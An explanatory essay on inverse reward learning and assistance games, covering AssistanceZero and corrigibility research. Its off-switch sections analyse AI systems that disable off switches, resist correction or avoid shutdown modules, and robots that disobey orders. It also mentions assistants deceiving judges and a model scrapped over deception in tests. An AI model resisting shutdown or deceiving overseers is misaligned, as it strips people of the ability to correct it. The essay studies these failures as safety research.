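To find out how much model errors matter for real people, researchers need to know what the participants want without inferring it from their behaviour. They can arrange this by paying participants for points, as in the data that Milli and Dragan used. They could then add known sources of error, such as a tempting immediate payment or a misleading map, and give the machine models of the participants that are wrong by different amounts. They should measure how much participants would lose if the machine acted on the inferred rewards in a new environment, since accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate goals. Losses that rose gradually as the models got worse would support refining IRL, while losses that jumped after small errors, even with only plausible reward functions allowed, would support the alternatives.

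Such an experiment would still cover only goals set by someone else. To study private wishes, researchers would have to rely on people's own reports, and Chan and colleagues point out in their study of irrationality that biases may distort those too.

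## Does acting together beat watching first and helping later?

In standard IRL, the machine first watches someone and settles on a reward function, then acts on it. In an assistance game, it keeps learning while it helps. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) argues for assistance because the machine can ask questions when the answers matter, do safe work in the meantime, and put off risky steps until it knows more. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the paper shows that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

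A small example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a robot is cooking a curry for someone who is asleep and will come down in half an hour. They are equally likely to want it spicy or mild. The right curry scores 10 points and the wrong one scores 0. Waking them loses 1 point, and serving dinner late loses 3.

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guess, and cook now | 5 |
| Let them sleep, ask when they come down, then cook | 7 |
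| Wake them, ask, then cook | 9 |
| Cook the rice and onions, ask when they come down, then add the chilli | 10 |

Only the last plan mixes learning with helping. Both curries need rice and onions, so the robot can safely start on those, but chilli can't be taken out once it's added. The robot also has no reason to ask about coriander if there is none in the house. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) similarly proposes that an agent should start on plans that may have large effects, but pause before any action that would destroy its *option value*, meaning its ability to pursue other goals later.

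In theory, the best assistant that acts alongside a person does at least as well as one that watches first and helps later, because watching first is one of the policies it can choose. This assumes that it has a correct model of the person. It is less clear whether a machine can find a good policy in a realistic task, and how much of the advantage would remain against a better reward learner.

### Reward learners can ask questions too

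A machine can ask useful questions without playing an assistance game. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that chooses the questions most useful for finding a good policy, whereas many older methods try to improve their estimate of the whole reward function. The newer method would therefore skip questions whose answers wouldn't change what the machine does. In simulated driving and robot control, it did significantly better than earlier methods.

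More recent work uses a person's demonstrations to decide what to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the mug upright every time but passes a laptop at widely varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the mug to think about it. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a movement τ as

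P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ(τ) measures one feature of the movement, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the behaviour, so the robot cannot distinguish indifference from inattention.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, and uses a language model to discard those that are probably irrelevant. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real arm. The new demonstrations they gave after an explanation raised the score of the learned reward function by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those they gave without one lowered it by 0.018. When people were shown what the robot had learned so far, the score fell by 0.016. These effects are small,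 and the explanations in the study always named the right feature, whereas a robot in use would sometimes name the wrong one.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, so its questions focus on the neglected features. In simulation, this method earned 13% more reward than the standard one after five questions. In a study with another 12 people, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward function, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. But people who attend to a single feature reveal little about how to balance it against the others. When the simulated demonstrator had neglected only one feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after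 a few questions and then declined.

These robots get part of the advantage of assistance because they ask about what matters. But they do not weigh a question against the delay it causes, or work on the rice while waiting for an answer. They could also miss the questions that matter most. Someone who wants to give up coffee but drinks it every morning shows no variation, so a robot using this test would conclude that the person had taught it carefully.

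### Reading an action as a message

People also convey information through their actions, and a machine designed to account for this can learn faster. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a person and a robot each place one more block to complete one of two shapes. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. A robot that uses IRL and initially gives the first shape a 20% probability always builds the second.

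Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this is a general problem. Suppose there are two possible goals, and the person takes an action that is among the best for both. If k actions are equally good for the first goal and m for the second, then even a perfectly rational person can raise the robot's probability for the first goal only to

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

where b is the initial probability. In the block game k is 1, m is 2 and b is 0.2, so the ceiling is one third. The robot needs more than one half before it will build the first shape.

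The person can get past this ceiling by thinking about how the robot will respond. Suppose they expect a robot that uses IRL but chooses its own action somewhat noisily, with β = 1. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1. Someone who wants the second shape can correctly start with a block at the side or on top. If they start at the side, the robot remains unsure and completes the second shape only 66% of the time. If they start on top, the robot rules out the first shape and completes the second 88% of the time, so they should start on top. A block at the side can then come only from someone who wants the first shape, and a robot that follows this reasoning will build that shape.

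This depends on people reasoning this way. The table shows how often the pair builds the right shape if 20% of people want the first shape and everyone acts without noise.

| | Robot uses IRL | Robot expects to be taught |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as though alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |

Someone who acts as though alone and wants the second shape starts at the side half the time, and the robot that expects teaching then builds the first shape instead. With these numbers, that robot does better than the one that uses IRL only if more than half of people teach. In Milli and Dragan's grid experiment, people who had been asked to teach often did not follow the model of a teacher, which suggests that designers should not count on most people teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching gives people more control, even if its model of them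 is inaccurate. That is true in this game, because a person who learns how the robot responds can get either shape, while nobody can get the first shape from the robot that uses IRL. But they tested the method only on simulated players, so it is unclear how quickly real people would learn to use that control.

### Learning a shared code over many rounds

In most games, some goals have no free signal of their own, and the players have to develop a code. Suppose a person can knock once or twice, and each day wants coffee, tea or water. The assistant's policy is in effect a menu with one drink for each signal, and the person picks the better of the two. Adding a drink to the menu helps less if there is already something similar on it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property, called submodularity, to guarantee about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies without searching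 through every pair.

Watching first and helping later is also a way to play the game, so the proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share applies to it too. The proof is therefore no reason to prefer either approach.

In these algorithms, the person repeatedly works out a good joint plan from past preferences, acts on their own half of it, and rarely changes it. The assistant only has to keep up with the changes. The total shortfall is then roughly what the plan loses compared with the target, plus what the assistant loses while catching up after each change. The designer can therefore use any assistant that tracks changes well.

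Few people would compute a joint plan before knocking for coffee, and the guarantee doesn't cover someone who knocks out of habit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on what can be learned if preferences change in response to earlier rounds, as they might if the assistant influenced what the person wants.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Early evidence suggested that machines could learn to help by practising with a partner. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained an agent alongside another that knew the task. The first agent learned to seek information, and it did significantly better with a human partner than the person did alone. But most work on assistance games used small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals.

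*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan of the house. Both can move, place blocks of different types, and break blocks. Each correct placement or removal earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so no program could keep a separate probability for each. The assistant can still help without knowing the whole plan, for instance by digging out the foundation once the person has marked the outline, but decorations require much more specific knowledge.

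The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but failed as an assistant. One reason is that the score depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant helped. Another is that sensible guesses often lose points. A block with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and most guesses early in training are worse than that, so PPO learned to build almost nothing.

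A simulated person used 200 building actions when working alone. The basic PPO assistant contributed 0% of the house, while the best of many variants contributed 7% and reduced the person's actions to 191. That variant earned reward only for blocks it placed itself, which made the reward less noisy. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

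### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates predicting what house the person wants to build from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by simulating possible moves, which is straightforward in chess because the rules determine the next position and the result. An assistant cannot do this directly, because the next state depends on what the person does and the score depends on a plan it cannot see.

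AssistanceZero fills these gaps with a neural network that takes in the history of the game and has four outputs. The first two, which come from AlphaZero, are the probability of choosing each action and an estimate of future reward. The third gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house. The fourth predicts the person's next action.

To choose an action, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It picks a promising action for itself, draws an action for the person from the fourth output, and works out the resulting state. It then averages the reward over the possible houses:

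R̂ = Σ p(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), summed over every possible θ

Here θ is the finished house, s is the current state, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and h′ is the history including those actions. The person's simulated action can therefore change the prediction of the house, just as a real one would. Each simulation continues until it reaches a new position, where the network estimates the remaining reward. After many simulations, the program favours the actions it tried most often, which are usually the ones that turned out well.

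During training, the assistant's predictions are compared with the true plan and with what the simulated person did next, which gives a much clearer training signal than the score alone. With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. In a separate test, a version without memory of earlier moves contributed nothing, so the assistant seems to rely heavily on what the person has already done.

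Like the supervised method of Schwarzer and colleagues, this one needs training examples with known goals. These were easy to get here because the researchers took the houses from an existing collection.

### Choosing a simulated person

The assistant needed far more practice than real people could provide, so Laidlaw and colleagues built a model of a human player. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They then compared eight models, four of which appear in the table. Prediction error measures how badly each model predicted the actions of people building alone.

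| Simulated person | Prediction error | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Plans with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| *Real people* | – | 42% | 95% |

The first two models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The pure imitator was best at predicting people's next action, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The last model uses tree search to look for rewarding actions while staying close to what the imitator would do, and it matched people's speed well.

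The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with the first two models did worst, and those trained with the imitate-and-plan models generally did best. The noisily rational model, which much of IRL relies on, led to worse help here as well as worse predictions, though the PPO version only approximates it.

### How much the assistant helped

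Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained roughly as developers train language models. For the first, they generated 10,000 sessions with a simulated builder and trained a network to predict the builder's next action without seeing the plans. This assistant acts when it is confident, like code-completion software. For the second, they trained the same network further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. The table shows averages over 1,000 sessions with the simulated person that imitates and plans.

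| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the person about 27% of the work, while the other two saved about 2%.

After a practice round, sixteen people then each built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation assistant, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero showed several behaviours that nobody had programmed. In one session it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra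 blocks, it removed the others.

This is strong evidence that a machine can learn to play a large assistance game well enough to help real people. The size of the problem had been a common reason to dismiss the approach.

### The rivals that are missing

The result is weaker evidence that assistance games beat other ways of training an assistant. The imitation assistant had only nine sessions with an expert helper to copy, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to make the most of them. AssistanceZero could practise on many houses and check its predictions against the true plans, and its advantage may come largely from that practice. A perfect copy of the human expert would presumably have been rated about 4.0, so imitation with far more data could in principle have scored higher than AssistanceZero.

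Laidlaw and colleagues give two main reasons for not running a full RLHF baseline. First, RLHF usually trains a single agent, and a second player complicates the standard techniques. Second, RLHF usually asks people to compare single responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They add that, for language models, imitation alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF.

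These are fair reasons for leaving out the most common version of RLHF, but people could instead compare recordings of longer stretches of building, as they compare clips of a simulated robot. Shani and colleagues had already published a version of RLHF for whole conversations in 2024. Training an assistant on such comparisons would show whether the advantage comes from the assistance game or from judging help over a longer period.

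The study also did not include a machine that watches first and helps later. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since AssistanceZero already predicts the house. One version could watch for five minutes, pick the most probable house, and then build it without updating its prediction. Another could update its prediction throughout but ignore how its own actions affect what the person does next. If the second version did nearly as well as AssistanceZero, most of the benefit would come from continuing to learn rather than from the more difficult task of planning for the person's reactions. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would be another useful comparison, because it would need no training examples with known goals.

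All the participants were trying to build the house from a plan on the screen. The experiment therefore tests how well a machine can discover a clear goal that someone is pursuing competently, which is the easiest case for any method that infers goals from behaviour.

### A plan for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a language model in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the person, who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be tests that the finished code must pass, some of them hidden from the simulated person.

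They expect two benefits over RLHF. An assistant trained on one response at a time has little reason to ask a clarifying question, because the question does not finish the task. If the reward depends on the whole conversation, a good question can lead to a higher reward. The assistant would also gain less from deceiving the person, since the judge would see the task description and could mark the work as a failure even if the person was satisfied.

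The first benefit seems likely if the tasks are too complicated to explain in one message. The second depends on the judge, because an assistant that learns to fool the judge would get the same reward as one that does the task. Hidden tests catch only the bugs that somebody thought to test for.

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly. Its score therefore doesn't show whether the network weighs the possible goals or has learned habits that work for houses like those in its training. A language model could likewise learn to ask questions in the kinds of conversation where questions earned rewards, without becoming cautious about unfamiliar requests. Developers could check this by holding back whole categories of task during training, then testing whether the model still asks before taking a step in those tasks that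 the person cannot undo.

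## Does uncertainty about the goal keep a machine open to correction?

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an assistance game, the machine's objective is to maximise a person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Supporters say this design can remove the machine's reason to resist. They argue that if the machine is unsure what the person wants, an attempt to stop it is evidence that it was about to do something bad for them, so it gains by leaving the off switch alone.

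### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this claim into a theorem. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch it off.

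Suppose a household robot could throw out a pile of old papers. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to this being worth +10 to the owner and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits for the owner's decision, an owner who always judges correctly will allow the action only when it is worth +10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting, even though it puts the probability that the owner will agree at 0.6.

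In general, the benefit of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]  and  P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

In this example, the robot gains 6 by waiting rather than switching itself off, and 4 by waiting rather than acting at once. Neither gain can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

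The argument works only because the owner's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that believed its owner's choice was just as unrelated to U would have the same reason to disable the switch.

The theorem depends on several other assumptions. The robot's objective must be the person's reward, its beliefs must allow for the truth, and the person must judge perfectly. There must be only one decision, and asking the person must have no downside. The person must know everything relevant that the robot knows, and the robot must have no other way to find out what the person wants. The safety claim holds only if these assumptions are at least roughly true in practice.

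### When the person makes mistakes

If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. At e = 0.1 this is 5, much better than acting at once. At e = 0.4 it is 2, which is no better.

The break-even point depends on how confident the robot is. If the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, waiting beats acting only when the owner's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the probability the robot gives to the action being bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will wait only for an owner who errs less than 1% of the time.

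We sometimes want a machine to ignore a person's attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But by the same logic, an overconfident machine would ignore a competent adult.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the noisily rational model assumes. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the benefit of waiting becomes

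σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. The second term is the value lost if someone overruled the robot equally often but at random. With a perfect judge and a mean of 2, waiting gains about 3.07 if the standard deviation is 10, but only about 0.008 if it is 1. So even a small penalty or a small risk of error could outweigh the benefit for a confident robot.

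A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot got the most reward when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its reason to wait but reduced the reward, and reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

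Obedience can similarly leave a person worse off over a series of orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders, then decides whether to obey. They prove that following every order is best only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model does better on average by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot followed fewer orders as it learned, until it followed only those that were best for the person. When the person was less rational, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more by disobeying.

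### Longer tasks, costly questions and private information

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes other assumptions. A corrigible robot is willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the person responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot learns that this proposal was bad, but another might be good, so it does nothing for a round and then proposes something else. The paper shows that giving the person a separate signal for "wait" can restore obedience. "Shut down" then means that no other proposal is worth hearing, so the robot has no reason to ignore it.

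Questions also take time. A robot that is 99% sure of a +10 action expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from asking a perfect judge, so it will not ask if the delay would lose more than 0.1. This seems reasonable for a task like picking up a mug. Freedman and Gleave point out that such a robot would still stop if told to, and that the robots in their examples mostly pause or act cautiously when they fail to defer. They suggest that deference may fail gracefully, though this depends on the robot having roughly the right beliefs.

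They also expect people to make more mistakes when judging long plans, so they suggest asking about small steps instead. One commenter objected that small steps can be harder to judge, since nobody can foresee the consequences of a few bits sent over the internet.

A machine may also know things that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

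| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average under version 1.0 and +2 under version 2.0, so the user agrees only under version 2.0, and the average over all four cases is 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. If the assistant could say which code it had, always asking would again be optimal, with an average of 2.

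Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer to a perfectly rational person if it can tell them everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the machine send one more type of message, makes the machine defer less. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give four conditions under which a machine in an assistance game shuts down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. Two of these are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that people never ask for an unnecessary shutdown.

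The file-deleting assistant does no harm by skipping the question, because the user is better off on average. But a user may find it hard to tell this assistant from one that skips the question because its beliefs are wrong.

### After the machine has learned

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting them use the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide what to do.

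Suppose the robot with the old papers could disable its switch and study its owner until it misjudged the action with probability d. This plan is worth 6 − 10d, while waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 − 10e. If studying does not reduce the payoff, the robot prefers this plan whenever d is smaller than e. After studying, the robot is also more confident, so it has less reason to defer to anyone.

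Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. The machine might allow this, because people know what they want and will probably pursue something closer to it. But by its own estimate, it would do better to resist, find out that people's favourite colour is red, and then fill the universe with red paperclips. Because it can foresee this from the start, it has a reason to resist before it has learned anything.

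Russell replied that the machine could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every alternative zero probability. With a better set of hypotheses, it would move towards what people actually want while acting cautiously and asking permission. Even if the true reward function were missing, a machine that pursued a close substitute might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had. Russell added that staying on to observe is an action people might object to, for instance if the machine is blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is sure that observing is harmless, it has a reason to ask about that too.

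Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop learning before it is certain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than what it would have to give up to get it. He also thinks that any learning rule people can currently state would settle on a goal far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needed to stop, but if the designers made a mistake in the rule, the machine would not let them correct it.

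The main question is whether the machine could settle on a wrong goal that it cannot correct. If its hypotheses include the true goal and it understands how people act, it will defer less only as it becomes more reliable, so little is lost. If either condition fails, it may defer less when people most need it to defer.

Russell's reply about the hypotheses does not cover every such failure. The truth was among the hypotheses of the machine that misread the coffee drinker's lapses, yet the machine still became almost certain of the opposite. If the person then told it to stop making coffee, it would obey only if its model of people implied that they almost never gave that order by mistake.

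### Errors the machine does not allow for

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple programming error can have the same effect. A machine chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky path is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A person who knows θ gives the machine orders. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the machine calculates that the risky path is worth 2 or 54.

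The faulty machine takes the risky path whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about θ. This loses the pair 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain in the other cases. An off switch on the risky path does not help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty machine estimates that continuing is worth at least 2.

If the programmers force the machine to obey the switch, the person can order the safe path and shut down any machine that disobeys. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But the faulty machine will avoid the switch if it can find a way. Carey considers giving the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then a machine with the correct function would shut down too and be useless. A reward exactly equal to what the machine expected to earn by continuing works if avoiding the switch carries a penalty,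 but fails if avoiding it earns even a trivial reward.

One reply is that the machine should have allowed for a sign error. Suppose the faulty machine gave this error its true probability of 10%, and so estimated a 5% chance that continuing would have a value of −50. If people order a shutdown by mistake at most 1% of the time, an order to shut down raises that chance to at least 84%, and the machine should obey. This would fix Carey's example, but the designers must think of the error beforehand and program the reasoning about it correctly. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning of this kind is impractical.

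Milli and colleagues propose a way for a machine to detect one kind of error in its model, a missing feature. Suppose a robot's model includes only the strength of coffee, and treats stronger as always better or always worse. The model can explain an order for the strongest or the weakest coffee, but under it nobody would prefer medium. The robot would therefore disobey someone who ordered medium because they liked the flavour.

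In the test, the robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in the simulations) and works out whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been its first. With one standard method of estimating preferences, a robot should follow nearly any first order that makes sense under its model. If it would have disobeyed many of the trial orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the test improved the performance of robots whose models lacked features and did no harm when the model was correct. Milli and colleagues also found that irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient, while missing features made them less obedient than they should have been. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

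The test cannot catch every error. Carey describes a machine that confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. It registers the person's choice as the same action every time, so it passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the machine may then ignore shutdown orders forever. The test might also miss the error about the coffee drinker, because their regular orders are consistent with a model in which they want coffee.

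Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious mistakes. The machine must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks such systems are probably feasible within assistance games, but leaves open how to build them.

### Building the uncertainty into a real machine

The off-switch result also assumes that the machine is already trying to maximise the person's reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this "a difficult open problem" and proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the machine several separate objectives in strict order, with safety above the task, because of a proof that no single reward signal can guarantee every standard property of a corrigible machine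 in a class of problems where the machine can tamper with that signal. A machine that aims at the person's actual reward should have no incentive to tamper, but developers would still have to build that aim into it.

Training may give a machine settled goals rather than uncertain ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's power to override a machine is a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal is, and calls the off-switch game the strongest reply to this. It conjectures that training normally produces settled goals, so the reply usually won't apply. The paper acknowledges a rival possibility, that training which rewards deference could make deference stable even without uncertainty. Which is right depends largely on how well such training carries over to new situations.

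Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, after deception and other misalignment in tests led OpenAI to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, Russell regrets having used the term "alignment" in 2014. People assume the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which Russell calls unattainable. Russell also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

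These remarks are consistent with assistance games, which start with a machine that does not know the goal. But they make the objections more pressing. If a machine never gets the goal exactly right, people may need to correct it at any time, and its remaining uncertainty helps only if it expects to learn something new from their orders. Russell also called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft. Inspectors could then block an unsafe model whether or not it had any reason to accept correction.

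## Do people have one reward function, and do choices or words show it better?

IRL and assistance games both assume that a person has a reward function for the machine to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often have no such function. If that is right, even a complete record of someone's behaviour may not reveal their reward function, because they may not have one.

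### Options that no single number can rank

Two options can be good or bad in such different ways that neither seems better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good.

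Suppose someone can't decide between taking a job abroad and staying, then learns that the job pays 1% more than they thought. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra pay would lead them to take the job, but they probably still can't decide. No set of numbers fits this pattern, because if leaving for the original pay and staying have the same value, and leaving for higher pay is worth more than leaving for the original pay, it must also be worth more than staying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such cases preferential gaps, and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have them.

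The traditional objection is that gaps are irrational because other people could exploit them. Since the person has no preference between staying and the job abroad at either salary, they might give up the better-paid job to stay, then give up staying for the job at its original pay. They would end up with the same job at lower pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, reply that the person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. This requires remembering past offers, but not ranking staying against leaving.

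### Preferences that people build and change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences derive from more basic values, such as health or pleasure. People judge options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then choose. A preference records only the result. Suppose two people have switched from coffee to tea, one to sleep better and the other to save money. They will probably react differently to free coffee at work, but a machine given only their preference for tea could not predict the difference.

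Preferences also change over time. Some changes are discoveries, as when a film subscriber learns that they like thrillers, and a machine can handle these by aiming at what the person would want if they were better informed. But people also practise an art to come to enjoy it, take up a new way of life, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a machine serving a person's current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways. For example, it might teach someone to be content with whatever is easy to provide. To rule this out, designers would need to say which influences on a person's values are legitimate, and there is no agreed way to do so.

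They conclude that a general assistant should follow the norms of its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A good assistant would admit that it is unsure what someone wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, put a person's values ahead of a passing request, and respect other people. Developers already do something like this in RLHF, where raters typically judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves.

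This is good advice for the person who might emigrate, because the assistant can explain the visa rules and the cost of living and leave the decision to them. It is less useful when someone says they are giving up coffee and then asks for a cup. The assistant must still decide whether the statement or the request expresses the person's values, which requires a normative assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so role norms add to preference learning more than they replace it.

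### Whether any fixed target can last

*The Specification Trap* draws the stronger conclusion that no fixed target is enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous machine aligned. Its argument combines Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and the problem that machines change the world for which their designers wrote the target.

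Consent is one of the paper's examples. A designer trains an assistant to get explicit approval before it does anything important. As the assistant becomes part of people's lives, they come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets approval every time, but the approval no longer protects people as the designer intended.

According to the paper, the known remedies undermine one another. A designer can keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up, but to act, the machine must weight them, pick arbitrarily, or ask someone, and by then the objectives may mean something different. The paper adds that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assume that the person has one.

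This last criticism is correct for the standard game. The rest depends on how often values conflict so badly that nobody can weigh them. The paper notes that asking a person about every decision would be impractical, but a machine that asked only about the hard ones might not need to ask often. The paper also acknowledges that it does not prove every fixed target must fail, and that fixed targets are often adequate for limited tools under human supervision. It favours a machine whose values keep developing through interaction with people. Nobody yet knows whether such a machine can be built, and its later values might be harder to predict.

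### A reward function as a working model

Supporters of IRL can accept much of this but reply that a reward function is only a model and just needs to be good enough for the task. For narrow tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree. People who are buying groceries or planning a trip can usually weigh cost against quality, and a reward function summarises these trade-offs compactly. A list of comparisons between all possible futures would be impossibly long and give little guidance in a new situation.

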